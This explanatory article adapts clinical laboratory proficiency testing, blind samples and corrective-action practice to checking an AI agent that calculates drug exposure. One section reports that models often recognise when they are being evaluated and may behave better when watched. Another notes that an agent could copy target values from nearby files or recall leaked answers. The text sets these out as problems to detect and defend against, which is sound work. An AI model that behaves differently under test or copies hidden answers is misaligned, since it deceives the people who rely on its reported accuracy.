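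The organiser might want a 90% chance of catching an agent that gets one dataset in ten wrong. If one wrong dataset is enough to fail the agent, the sample-size formula from validation gives ln 0.10 / ln 0.90 = 21.9, so the round needs 22 datasets. The table compares this design with a CLIA event, in which a participant fails only if it misses at least two of five.

| Agent's true error rate | Caught by a CLIA-style event of 5 | Caught by one round of 22 | Caught by three rounds of 22 |
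|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 48% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 36% | 74% |
| 5% | 2% | 68% | 97% |
| 10% | 8% | 90% | 99.9% |

Even an agent with a 1% error rate would fail a fifth of these rounds, so a single failure should lead to an investigation, not a ban. As in validation, the figures hold only if the datasets are representative of the agent's work.

The organiser could make the files realistic by borrowing the approach from sequencing. Each company would submit an old file without personal details, and the organiser would replace the concentrations but keep the column names, units and any oddities. Chemists check commutability by measuring patients' samples and the test material with two methods and seeing whether the methods differ by the same amount on the test material as on the patients' samples. The organiser could similarly have an agent and a specialist analyse both real and simulated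 files. If they disagree on 4% of a large set of real files but on none of the simulated ones, the simulated files are too easy.

A script can grade the AUC and half-life against the 2% limit in the company's protocol, and a specialist can settle disputes. Other answers need a different kind of scoring, for which CLIA's rules offer some models. When laboratories identify bacteria, the programme penalises them for reporting organisms that are not there:

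score = 100% × correct organisms reported / (organisms present + incorrect organisms reported)

The organiser could use the same formula when agents have to report errors in the data. If a file contains two planted errors, and an agent finds both but also reports one that does not exist, it scores 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. Without the penalty for false reports, an agent could get full marks by flagging everything.

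Pap smear scoring also depends on how serious a mistake is. In a test of ten slides, a correct answer earns 10 points, and calling a high-grade lesion normal loses 5. In an AUC round, the organiser could deduct more for an exposure that is 30% too low than for a refusal to calculate one.

When a real file has no computable answer, for instance because it is unclear whether an odd concentration is a laboratory error, the organiser can use a panel of experts. For Pap smear slides, the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires unanimous agreement from at least three certified pathologists, and a tissue biopsy to confirm any premalignant or malignant finding. Three specialists could judge the ambiguous files in the same way, without seeing any agent's answer. But if the organiser discards every file the specialists disagree on, the round will be easier than the agents' normal work.

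### When most participants use the same model

Consensus is a risky source of target values for AI, because many companies may use the same model. Suppose 16 of the 20 companies in a round use a model that leaves out the tail of the curve in one dataset, so they report an AUC of 14 while the other four report the correct value of 20. Under CLIA's consensus rule, 14 would count as the correct answer because 80% of the participants agree on it.

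Averaging the results would not help. The mean of all 20 is 15.2, and the correct results are only about two standard deviations from it, so the programme would not remove them as outliers. Even with a generous acceptance limit of 15%, only results from 12.9 to 17.5 would pass, which includes the 16 wrong answers but not the four correct ones.

Grading by peer group would also miss the error. If the organiser graded users of the same model against one another, all 16 would match their group's mean exactly, much as a laboratory could match its peer group in the sodium comparison. CMS's reason for banning peer groups based on reagent lots applies equally to groups based on model versions.

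Products with different names can run on the same model. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, Claude and Perplexity Pro both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a vote among the five systems would have counted that model twice. The organiser should ask each participant which model its pipeline uses.

That information is useful once the organiser has graded everyone against a calculated target value. If all users of one model make the same mistake, the cause is probably the model, and the supplier may have to fix it. If only one company makes the mistake, it should first check its own prompt, code or data. The organiser also has to calculate the target values without the participants' models, because using one of them to write the reference programs could put the same mistake in both the answers and the target value.

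## Hiding the test samples and keeping the answers secret

In open testing, the laboratory knows which samples are tests but not the correct results. In a CLIA testing event, for example, five samples arrive from the PT programme in a labelled package, on a schedule announced in advance, and the laboratory is not told how much glucose they contain. In blind testing, the organiser also disguises the samples as routine work, so the staff have no reason to treat them differently. Some US agencies call open testing single-blind and blind testing double-blind.

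### Rules that take the place of disguise

Because staff can recognise the samples, CLIA regulates what they do with them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the people who normally perform a test must also perform it on the PT samples, alongside patients' samples and with the usual method. They must measure each PT sample as many times as they would measure a patient's. They must not discuss the results with other laboratories, or with other sites of their own, until the deadline for submitting results has passed. The analyst and the laboratory director sign a statement that the samples were tested as part of the routine workload. The laboratory keeps this statement and records of every step for at least two years.

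The rule on repeats stops a laboratory from appearing more precise than it is. Suppose a method has no constant error, but its glucose results scatter with a coefficient of variation of 6%. A single measurement falls outside the 8% limit 18% of the time, so the laboratory passes 77% of events. If the staff measure each test sample four times and report the mean, the scatter halves, fewer than 1% of results fall outside the limit, and the laboratory passes almost every event. The laboratory measures patients' samples only once, so their results still have 6% scatter.

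*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* lists this kind of averaging among the weaknesses of open rounds. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments when test samples arrive.

In *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories Performing Nonwaived Testing*, CMS instructs inspectors to search the records for signs that PT samples received special handling. They check who tested the samples, how often, and whether the laboratory used the same procedure for patient samples. Some differences are legitimate, such as longer mixing when a PT sample needs it, but the laboratory should document them. *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban*, from the trade publication G2 Intelligence, points out that no outsider watches the testing, so the system relies largely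 on laboratories' honesty.

### A hospital that sent its samples away

A laboratory must not send a PT sample to another laboratory for any analysis that its own certificate covers, and a laboratory that receives such a sample must notify CMS. Victor Valley Community Hospital in California broke the first of these rules in 2007, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Victor Valley Community Hospital/Clinical Laboratory and Tomasz Pawlowski, M.D* (2010). The College of American Pathologists had sent the hospital two bacterial samples. The staff did the tests they could but lacked the means to characterise the bacteria completely. A technician then sent both samples, clearly marked as proficiency samples, to the laboratory Quest Diagnostics. Quest did not test them, and it telephoned CMS four days later.

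CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate. The hospital argued that it had not tried to deceive anyone or known that it was breaking the law. In October 2010, the board upheld the revocation because the technician had sent the samples on purpose, whatever her motive. It cited an earlier case in which a clinic with a history of failed proficiency tests had followed advice to seek help from another laboratory. The clinic later sent its test samples to that laboratory, and it lost in court.

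Revocation was then mandatory for intentional referrals. G2 Intelligence reported that a 2012 law let CMS choose a milder penalty. Under the current rules, a referral counts as improper but not intentional if the laboratory asked only for follow-up testing that its written procedures require for patients' samples. This exception does not apply to a "repeat proficiency testing referral", a second referral within a period that covers the two previous inspection cycles.

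The Victor Valley case was discovered because the technician labelled the samples honestly and the other laboratory, Quest, reported them to CMS. If she had presented them as patients' samples, Quest would have had no obvious reason to call. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is.

### The same blood, sent openly and in disguise

An organiser can measure how much open testing overstates laboratories' performance by sending each laboratory some portions of the same material openly through a PT programme and others disguised as samples from routine patients. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) did this in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, with up to 72 pools of blood of differing lead content and up to 42 certified laboratories. They graded both kinds of sample by CLIA's limit for lead at the time, which was 4 µg/dL or 10%, whichever was larger.

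Of the blind results, 17.7% were unacceptable, compared with 4.5% of the open ones. In the first phase, 13 of the 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on blind and open samples. Seven laboratories scored below 80% overall on the blind samples but passed on the open ones. Two of the seven had discrepancies so large that the researchers investigated further.

Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort with open samples, but that in most cases the difference is clinically insignificant and would probably not affect a laboratory's PT record. This holds across all 22 laboratories, since 15 did not go from a pass to a failure, but not among the 13 with a significant difference, since seven of those did. An unacceptable result is also a sizable error, because for a child with 10 µg/dL of lead in the blood, it is wrong by more than 4 µg/dL,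 or 40%.

The gap would also affect how often regulators see a laboratory fail. A laboratory that misses 4.5% of samples passes 98% of five-sample events and has about a 0.1% chance of an unsuccessful rating within three events. A laboratory that misses 17.7% passes 78% of events and has a 12% chance of an unsuccessful rating. These figures are for a laboratory with the average miss rate, but the misses were probably concentrated in the seven laboratories that failed.

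Extra care may not explain the whole gap. A disguised sample has a false name and invented paperwork, and it passes through more hands than an open one, so some of the blind errors may have occurred when the laboratory received the samples or reported the results. Such errors matter just as much to a patient, but a mistake by whoever prepared the disguised sample would count unfairly against the laboratory.

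### The EPA's trial with dust and paint

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar comparison for laboratories that measure lead in homes. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes how 12 clients, mostly private lead inspectors, added disguised test samples to the batches they sent to 12 laboratories, in three rounds in 1998. The samples were dust wipes, with two different amounts of lead, and portions of ground paint. They came from the same material as the samples in an open round that the laboratories had completed shortly before.

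All of these laboratories' results were acceptable in the open round, but in the blind rounds 29 of 257 results (11%) were outside the same limits. The average result did not differ significantly from the target value, so the laboratories were not reading consistently high or low. But the standard deviation of the dust results was about twice that of the open round, even after the analysts removed extreme values.

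These laboratories reported only 31 results in the open round, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If each result had independently had an 11% chance of missing the limit, all 31 would have passed about 2% of the time. But the misses in the blind testing were concentrated in a few laboratories, so luck is a more plausible explanation for the clean open round than the 2% figure implies.

The trial was most informative about practical problems. Of the 19 clients who signed up, seven never sent sample containers or never reported results. Many clients were small firms that could not afford extra analyses, so the EPA reimbursed them. The EPA excluded soil because a test portion weighed about 1 gram, while inspectors usually send 5 to 10 grams. The test paint was a fine powder, unlike the chips that inspectors collect, so clients had to describe it as paint from brick or concrete, or as dust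 contaminated with paint. Inspectors who collected dust with baby wipes could not submit dust samples, because the test dust was on a smaller, thinner wipe.

The disguise also caused errors. Clients invented a place in a house for each sample, and some invented the floor area it came from. The organisers then could not tell whether some results gave the total lead or the lead per square foot, and had to call the clients to find out. The EPA noted that several test samples with similar, unusually high results could make a laboratory suspicious, especially in a large batch.

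### Why one blind programme ended

For nearly 30 years, transport companies in the United States had to send blind samples to drug-testing laboratories. A company, or a firm acting for it, submitted a sample of known content under a fictitious donor's name. The Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) ended this requirement in January 2018.

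The department said that blind samples had not revealed a single false positive in more than 25 years, and that it wanted to spare employers unnecessary cost and paperwork. Laboratories still had regular inspections and quarterly proficiency tests, and an employee who disputed a positive result could have a second portion of the same sample tested. Of the 25 comments on the proposal, 15 supported it, mainly from employers and the testing industry, and ten opposed it, some from labour organisations.

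A clean record is good evidence of a low false-positive rate if it covers enough samples. About 3,000 drug-free samples without a false positive would rule out a rate above 0.1%. But a clean record provides no evidence about false negatives, which employees have no reason to appeal. The programme itself may also have contributed to the clean record. Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional blind tests may deter laboratories from giving test samples special care. A laboratory that expects such tests has a reason to be careful with every sample.

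### Houston's disguised cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began blind testing of its own work in September 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a quality division, separate from the laboratory's sections, prepares the cases. To imitate a drink-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the vendor's labels and packs the tubes in the kit that police officers use. It invents a suspect with a name, date of birth and driving licence number. If a case needs a request from the police, the division submits one in the name of an officer who has given permission. In 2018 it aimed for blind cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly work.

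By the end of that year, analysts had completed 901 blind cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. In 40 of the 901, firearms examiners knew they were blindly checking a colleague's conclusion. Excluding those 40, analysts recognised 6% of the cases overall, with rates of 3% in toxicology and 11% in seized drugs.

Small details revealed which cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began to write with their nondominant hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical spectra. Another analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold one.

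Analysts who spot a blind case receive a gift card, while a wrong guess costs them a dollar. They must explain what made them suspicious, and the quality division uses their reasons to disguise future cases better. The 6% figure is still a minimum, because analysts may suspect a test without reporting it.

The perfect record is stronger evidence in some sections than in others. By the sample-size formula used in validation, 381 error-free toxicology cases rule out an error rate above 0.8%, whereas 16 DNA cases rule out only rates above 17%. A satisfactory case could also contain a mistake. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint processing, so the laboratory added another check. An open test probably would not have revealed this error, because its samples don't arrive with the normal police paperwork.

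A test should count missing answers separately from wrong ones. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases in which examiners had to decide whether the same gun had fired two items. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match, but they called 119 of 386 true matches and 106 of 143 true non-matches inconclusive. The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer if it is technically sound, and it had made some of the comparisons difficult on purpose. Even so, the error rate of zero is a poor guide to how often the examiners reached a conclusion. The company should likewise count the invented agent's refusals separately from its wrong AUCs.

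### When the model recognises a test

Disguising the test samples solves only part of the problem for an AI pipeline. The model may recognise a test, it may already have seen the answer, or the people who run the pipeline may tune it to the test, and each of these problems needs its own remedy.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can recognise tests. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human judges reached 92%. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which suggests that tests of agents are harder to disguise.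 Newer models may be better still. However, the researchers asked the models directly, so the figures do not show how often a model considers during a task whether it is being tested.

Some models behave better when they suspect that someone is testing their conduct, but that doesn't show that they also do ordinary analytical work, such as calculating an AUC, more accurately. Suspecting a test could make an agent more or less accurate. It might check its units twice, or it might treat a tidy file with four samples as a textbook exercise, fit a perfect exponential curve and report 20.0 when the plan's linear rule gives 21.0.

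The company can measure the effect by repeating the blood lead experiment with its agent. It would prepare datasets of equal difficulty, present half of them openly as a test and disguise the rest as routine requests. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2% on open tests and 5% on disguised ones. The company would need about 600 datasets of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 100 of each, it could reliably detect only a much larger difference. If the error rates are similar, the company can use open tests, which take less work, for most purposes.

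### When the answer has leaked

A model can give the right answer to a test without doing the analysis if the answer was in its training data. For example, the statistical program R comes with a set of theophylline concentrations from 12 people, which many tutorials use. A model might reproduce a published AUC for one of those people instead of calculating it. Disguising the request would not prevent this, because the concentrations identify the dataset.

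The tester can also detect this kind of recall by doubling every concentration, which may already be part of validation. The correct AUC then doubles too, but an agent relying on memory may repeat the published figure. Another check is to compare the agent's error rates on public datasets and newly simulated ones of the same difficulty. If the agent does much better on the public datasets, the tester should disregard those results.

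Answers can also leak within the company. The agent can open files, so it may find the target values in a neighbouring folder, or the true clearance in a hidden column of a spreadsheet. It may also have notes from an earlier session on the same dataset. A correct AUC is not evidence of a sound analysis if the agent copied it, so the quality group should keep the simulation program and the target values on a system that the agent's account cannot reach. It should also check the agent's log for any files the agent opened that the task did not require.

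Each use of a dataset is another chance for it to leak. If the company rents its model, the supplier receives the concentrations with every request, along with the agent's answer, right or wrong. Depending on the contract, the supplier may use this data for training, so a model version released a few months later may have been trained on a dataset that was secret when first used.

### When people tune the pipeline to the test

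Most of CLIA's handling rules concern people, but they apply to an AI pipeline with little change. The company should use the same model version, prompt and tools for a test as for routine work, and run the agent the same number of times, as in validation. Suppose the agent randomly leaves out the tail of the curve in 10% of runs. If the company runs it once per dataset, 10% of the AUCs are wrong. If the company runs it three times and reports the median, only 2.8% are wrong. Using three runs only for tests would therefore hide most of the errors.

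The ban on sending samples elsewhere can also be applied to AI agents. An agent that normally asks a second model to check its code may do so in a test, but staff who bring in a stronger model or a specialist only for the test files are doing what the technician at Victor Valley did. A company can document this better than a laboratory can, because a script can record the model version, the prompt and the number of runs for every dataset. Such a log is stronger evidence than a signed statement, as long as the people who want to pass the test cannot edit it.

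Tuning can also happen without intent to cheat. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 59 datasets, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing all 59 without an error. If the versions make their errors independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one version will make no errors. The team would naturally choose that version and conclude that its error rate was below 5%.

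Keeping development and test data separate, as the draft Annex 22 also requires, prevents this if someone else tests only the chosen version and does so only once. If the team can request scores without limit, it can learn something about the test data even from total scores, so the company should also limit the number of attempts.

### Disguising a known-answer dataset

The company in the running example needs 120 known-answer datasets a month. A small quality group, separate from the people who maintain the agent, should prepare them.

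Like the organiser of an external round, the group can put new concentrations into a real file. It should keep the number of decimal places, the order of rows and any stray comments. This avoids the EPA's problem with ground paint, because the test material has the same form as the real material. The group should use many files as templates, since the agent or its reviewers may recognise one that is reused every month.

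Next, the group adds measurement noise. Random errors of a few percent might change the six exact concentrations in the example to 2.06, 1.74, 1.74, 1.31, 0.94 and 0.56 mg/L. As in validation, the group has to calculate the target value from the figures the agent receives. With the linear rule and a slope from the last three points, the target is now 19.5 mg·h/L instead of 20.1, so a tester who kept the old value would fail agents that had done the work correctly.

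The file's name, creation date, author and folder should also fit the trial it supposedly comes from. If a script produces all 120 files in the same minute, their creation times can reveal that they are tests, much as the consecutive case numbers did in Houston. The participant number should fit the trial's sequence without duplicating a real participant's.

The wording of a request can also reveal that it is a test. If scientists at the company usually write "AUC and t½ for subject 014 please, same as last week", a request that explains the task in full and asks for three decimal places would stand out. The group can copy the wording of old requests and, as in Houston, send the test request in the name of a colleague who has agreed, and who has to know about the test in case the agent or a reviewer has a question.

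The dataset then goes through the normal queue, at an ordinary time of day and at a random place in the batch. Anyone who reviews the agent's results before release should not know which datasets are tests either. Otherwise they may check those more carefully, and the company will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

A fictitious result must never enter a real trial. Houston kept the invented identities in its fingerprint test cases out of the state and national databases because of a similar risk. The company's quality group should keep a confidential list of test datasets and have the release system remove their results after review. It should test the removal step on a few files before the program starts, because a missed removal would add a nonexistent person to the trial's data.

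The group retires the dataset after one use. It can still use the dataset to train staff or develop prompts, but no longer as evidence of the agent's accuracy. Each test therefore needs a new dataset, and the extra work is a reason to reserve full disguise for the datasets that support the most important claims.

### Checking the disguise

The quality group can test its disguise before relying on it. It mixes 50 test files with 50 real ones, withholds the confidential list and asks a judge to tell them apart. The judge can be a colleague who knows the real data well, or the same model that the agent uses, run in a separate session so that the question does not alert the agent while it works. A judge who guesses will get about 50 right and has only a 4% chance of getting 59 or more. A score of 59 or more therefore suggests that the test files differ from the real ones in some way, and the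 judge's reasons may show how.

A lower score is weaker evidence, because a modest ability to tell the files apart can easily go unnoticed. A judge who can classify 60% of such files correctly will reach 59 out of 100 only 62% of the time. The group can repeat the check with new files, or use a conventional program to compare file sizes, dates, decimal places and the scatter of the concentrations.

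The group should also report how often the judge mistakes a real file for a test. Suppose the model flags 60% of test files and 10% of real ones. In a batch of six test files and 50 real ones, it would flag about four test files and five real ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. If it then worked more carefully on every file it flagged, its test results would still overstate how well it does on real work, because it would take extra care with 60% of the test files but only 10% of the real ones.

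## Responding to a failed test or a changed model

If the agent returns an AUC of 14.2 mg·h/L for a disguised dataset whose target value is 19.5, the company should hold back the agent's results until it knows how far the problem extends. A clinical laboratory likewise stops reporting the affected analyte. According to the eCFR, if the stop delays results, the laboratory must decide whether to warn the doctors who ordered each test, based on how urgent the test is.

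### Ruling out clerical and sample faults

A sound method can still fail a test, so investigators check the simplest explanations first. Ibrahim, Dosoo and colleagues (2012), in *Good Clinical Laboratory Practices Improved Proficiency Testing Performance at Clinical Trials Centers*, gave four research laboratories in Ghana and Burkina Faso a checklist for investigating failures. The first items are whether the submitted figure matches the instrument's printout and has the right unit and decimal point. Later items cover earlier rounds, QC results from the month before and after, changes of reagent lot, and how the test samples were handled.

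For the agent, a script can check that the AUC in the log matches the one in the results table and that the grader used the right target value. The quality group should also recalculate the target, in case someone added noise to the concentrations without updating it. None of these errors would explain 14.2, which is the area up to the last sample, without the tail.

The cause of the failure determines how much work follows. Under CAP's *Review of patient results in response to a PT failure* (2015), a laboratory does not have to review patients' results after a clerical slip that is unlikely to affect patients, such as a technician miscopying a figure onto the PT form when nobody copies patients' results by hand. It also does not have to review them if the test material was faulty and the PT programme documents the fault. But if the cause lies in a procedure or measurement that patients'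 samples also go through, the laboratory must review a selection of patients' results. Laboratories therefore have a reason to prefer a clerical explanation, and the company should accept one only if the log supports it.

### What causes failures in practice

Published estimates of the share due to clerical error range from 9% to 72%. The figures below come from Ibrahim and colleagues; Keppens, Schuuring and Dequeker's *Causes behind error rates for predictive biomarker testing* (2020); and a Ugandan study, *Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program*.

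| Laboratories | Failures due to clerical error |
|---|---|
| Clinical chemistry laboratories in one evaluation | 72% |
| Participants in CAP surveys, 2007 | 51% |
| Tuberculosis laboratories in Uganda | 24% |
| Four research laboratories in Ghana and Burkina Faso, 2009–2010 | 12% |
| Laboratories testing lung and bowel tumours, 2014–2018 | 9% |

The first two figures are second-hand. The figures vary partly because the laboratories did different work. The tumour laboratories had to interpret stained tissue, and misinterpretation was the most common cause of error for lung tumours, at 32%. In Ghana and Burkina Faso, 73% of errors were methodological, often because staff had calibrated an instrument badly or not at all. The laboratories also identified the causes of their own errors, and Keppens and colleagues received explanations for only 514 of 1,167 errors.

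Other surveys use broader categories. *The causes of unsatisfactory performance in proficiency testing*, by Whetton, Firth and colleagues, is based on 361 survey responses from early 2023, covering 993 poor results. Human error was the most common cause, but this category included inexperience and misinterpretation as well as copying mistakes.

None of these percentages is a sound estimate for an AI pipeline. An agent that writes its AUC straight into the results table doesn't copy anything by hand. If it reports the wrong unit in a test, it can make the same mistake with real data. The company would have to count the causes of its own failures.

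### Finding the cause in an AI pipeline

The next step is to run the failed dataset again, perhaps ten times in fresh sessions. If the agent returns 14.2 every time, the fault is constant. The company can then restore one part of the pipeline at a time, such as the previous prompt, software library or model version. If the AUC returns to 19.5 with the old library, the cause is probably the new library or a mismatch between it and another part.

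The original failure still counts even if all ten reruns are correct, because an agent that leaves out the tail in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of getting ten reruns right.

In *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, Kayla Britt of Britt Biocomputing distinguishes faults that investigators can locate from variation intrinsic to a system. (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive action.) In her example, an agent reviewing manufacturing records checks a result against an approved limit for the wrong strength of the product. The result is within that limit, so the agent does not alert the quality staff. "The agent missed it" describes the event but does not show where the fault is, which might be in how the agent selects documents.

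Britt's method requires a measured baseline. If validation showed an error rate of about 1%, one failure among the month's 120 known-answer datasets is unsurprising. A company that edits the prompt after every such failure may introduce new faults. To avoid this, Ibrahim and colleagues left their methods unchanged after random errors. But they called an error random when they could not explain it otherwise, so some of these errors could have come from an undetected fault.

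Intrinsic variation still needs a remedy if it causes too many errors. The company can report the median of three runs or have the agent pass the cleaned data to a validated program. In either case, it then has to validate the new arrangement.

### Correcting the fault and recording it

CLIA requires a laboratory with an unsatisfactory score to train staff and obtain the technical help needed to correct the problem, unless the score was for failing to take part. The laboratory must document the remedial action and keep the record for two years from the event (eCFR, *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*). A laboratory that scores zero because it returned its results late must verify its accuracy another way (eCFR, *§ 493.1236 Standard*). By the same logic, an unfinished run on a known-answer dataset is no evidence that an AI agent is accurate.

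Training is a common response. Whetton and colleagues found that laboratories used it in 200 of 252 cases of human error. But in *Managing Deviating EQA Results*, a survey of laboratories that test tumours, respondents took no action after 142 of 514 errors.

There is some evidence that a thorough response works. In the four African laboratories, the share of PT surveys passed rose from 58% in 2009 to 88% in 2010. Staff had received training, and the laboratories had also qualified their equipment, hired an engineer and introduced a second check of every submitted result. Clerical errors fell from 31 to 10, even though surveys rose from 24 to 32. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not tell which measure helped most. Some causes of failure lay outside the laboratories. Only one of the four reagent suppliers visited without notice had temperature records, and its refrigerators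 were too warm.

Retraining a technician has no direct counterpart for an AI agent. The closest is editing the prompt, which changes the pipeline and so must also be tested. If the agent then passes the dataset it failed, that is weak evidence that the correction works, because the developers have seen that dataset. If the fault affected tablet files, the agent should process 59 new tablet files without an error, as in the original validation.

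The record should include the failed result, the evidence for the cause, the exact change and the new test results. CLIA also requires laboratories to review whether their corrective actions worked. For the agent, this could mean checking the next month's failures for the same fault.

### Which released results are in doubt

When a QC sample fails, a clinical laboratory must evaluate all patients' results from the failed run and from the period since the last acceptable run. If the company analyses 250 datasets a week and runs one check a week, a fault that starts just after a passed check can affect about 250 results before the next check. If the fault starts at a random time between checks, the average is 125.

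A check can also miss the fault. If N results fall between checks, and each check independently has a chance m of missing the fault, then for a fault that starts just after a check

average number of affected results = N / (1 − m)

| Interval between checks | Check never misses | Misses 20% of the time | Misses 50% | Misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month (1,000 results) | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
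| A week (250) | 250 | 313 | 500 | 1,250 |
| A working day (50) | 50 | 63 | 100 | 250 |
| Ten results | 10 | 13 | 20 | 50 |

A daily check that misses the fault 80% of the time is therefore no better than a weekly check that always catches it. The formula also assumes that each check uses a new dataset. If the company reuses one injection file, the checks will never detect a fault that affects only tablets.

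Reviewing results back to the last passed check is enough only if that check would have caught the fault. If checks miss the fault half the time, the company should go back five passed checks, because an older fault would have had only a 3% chance of being missed by all five. With weekly checks, that means reviewing 1,250 results. The company may be able to review fewer if it can tell from the log that the fault began with a software update at a known time.

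External rounds take longer to reveal a failure. A PT programme may take up to 60 days after the submission deadline to return its scores, and at 250 results a week the company would release about 2,100 more in that time. In *Managing Deviating EQA Results*, laboratories discovered 365 of 435 errors only after the organiser's report arrived.

Some highly automated laboratories limit the damage from a fault by holding all results until the next scheduled check has passed, which *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* calls bracketed control. With a daily check that misses 20% of faults, this would reduce the average number of affected results that reach users from 63 to 13. It would also delay results by up to a working day, which is acceptable for a trial's exposure figures but may not be for an urgent blood test.

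"Affected" here means analyzed while the fault existed. If tablet files make up a fifth of the work and the agent misreads half of them, about 25 of 250 results will be wrong. The company can find them by rerunning all 250 files through the corrected pipeline and having a specialist examine every AUC that changes by more than 2%.

Laboratories often have too little blood left to retest every sample. CAP suggests retesting any stored samples that are still stable, comparing a patient's results before and after the correction, or comparing the average of all patients' results in the two periods. Comparing averages works best when a fault affects every result. In Pennsylvania the wrong ISI lowered every INR, so the average would probably have revealed it. But if a tenth of the agent's AUCs are 30% too low, the mean falls by only 3%. If exposure varies between people with a coefficient of variation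 of 40%, the mean of 250 AUCs has a standard error of 2.5%, so a 3% fall could easily be due to chance.

When a laboratory finds a wrong result, it must promptly notify the person who ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both versions. The company should do the same for the trial's statisticians, who may already have used the wrong AUC.

### Penalties for repeated failure

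The first time a laboratory's performance is unsuccessful, meaning that it has failed two consecutive events or two of three, CMS may order training or technical assistance instead of a penalty. CMS cannot do this if patients are in immediate danger, or if the laboratory has a poor record or cannot show that it has taken steps to correct the problem.

Otherwise, CMS can suspend, limit or revoke the laboratory's certificate. It can also dictate a plan of correction, have state inspectors monitor the work at the laboratory's expense, or fine the laboratory. Before annual adjustments, fines range from $50 to $3,000 per day or per violation, or from $3,050 to $10,000 if patients are in immediate danger. If CMS suspends or revokes the certificate, the laboratory also loses its Medicare payments. The government publishes a yearly list of penalised laboratories.

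CMS normally has to win a hearing before it can suspend a certificate, but it can act sooner if patients are in immediate danger. A suspension for failed proficiency tests lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two consecutive events before CMS considers reinstating it. This is a fairly weak test because each event has only five samples, so a laboratory that still gets 20% of samples wrong on average has a 54% chance of passing both events.

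The company could usefully copy the limited certificate, under which a laboratory loses one type of test and keeps the rest. It could return tablet files to specialists while the agent continues with injections. If tablets make up a fifth of the known-answer datasets, the agent will be tested offline on 48 tablet datasets in two months. Passing all 48 would rule out an error rate above about 6%, which is stronger evidence than CMS requires but weaker than the original 59.

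### How M10 scales retesting to a change

A correction usually changes the method, and so do many routine decisions. ICH's M10 guideline distinguishes three kinds of validation.

A full validation covers every characteristic of the method. A laboratory needs a full validation when it sets up a new method, adopts a method from the scientific literature, or uses a commercial kit for something other than its original purpose.

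A partial validation covers changes to a method that has passed a full validation. It can range from one determination of accuracy and precision to almost a full validation. Typical triggers are a move to another laboratory, a new detection system, smaller samples from children, or a switch from plasma to serum. For methods that use antibodies, a new lot of a critical reagent can also trigger one. The laboratory chooses tests to suit the change, but the pass marks are the same as in a full validation.

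Cross validation compares two methods or laboratories on the same samples. It is necessary when data from both will be combined, within a study or across studies that support a decision about dosing, safety or efficacy. Analysts use each method to measure quality control samples at three levels, at least three times each, preferably before the main analysis. M10 suggests ways of measuring the difference between the methods but doesn't set a limit on how large it can be. It strongly discourages using more than one method for the same analyte in a trial that compares two versions of a medicine.

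### Changes to an AI pipeline

M10 has no rules for AI models, but its three levels can be adapted to the agent:

| Change | Laboratory counterpart | Suggested retest |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | new sample preparation | partial: files the edit concerns, plus a sample of all others |
| New tool or software library | new detection system | partial: file reading, calculations and output |
| Files from a third laboratory | plasma to serum | partial: 59 new datasets in that format |
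| New version of the same model | no close counterpart | nearly full |
| Another supplier's model | new method | full |
| Repeated doses instead of single ones | new purpose | full for the new kind of data |
| Two model versions in one trial | two methods in one study | cross validation |

Partial validation works in chemistry because analysts usually know what a change can affect. A new anticoagulant may alter how the drug behaves in the sample, but it cannot alter the formula for the calibration curve. The company cannot be as sure what a change to a prompt will affect. An added sentence about decimal places might lead the agent to write its code differently and drop the tail. The company should therefore test the agent on a broad set of old datasets after every change, however small. These datasets are easy to reuse and good for finding new faults, but a claim about the error rate still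 requires new datasets.

### When the supplier changes the model

Some suppliers let customers request a specific dated version of a model, while others offer a general name that always refers to the newest one. The company should choose a dated version where it can. Even then, the supplier may change the software around the model, and will eventually retire the old version. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes.

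In the study of reference intervals by Meyer and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers varied far less than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model from the same supplier, so the precision measured on one model was a poor guide to the precision of the other. The study cannot show how much an update would alter a current agent that runs code.

Two versions of a model can have the same error rate but make different mistakes. If each gets three of the same 300 datasets wrong, with no overlap, both have an error rate of 1%, but six people's calculated exposures depend on which version the company used. The company should therefore run both versions on the same files and examine each dataset whose result changes. If ten results change between right and wrong, and nine of those become wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that bad about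 1% of the time.

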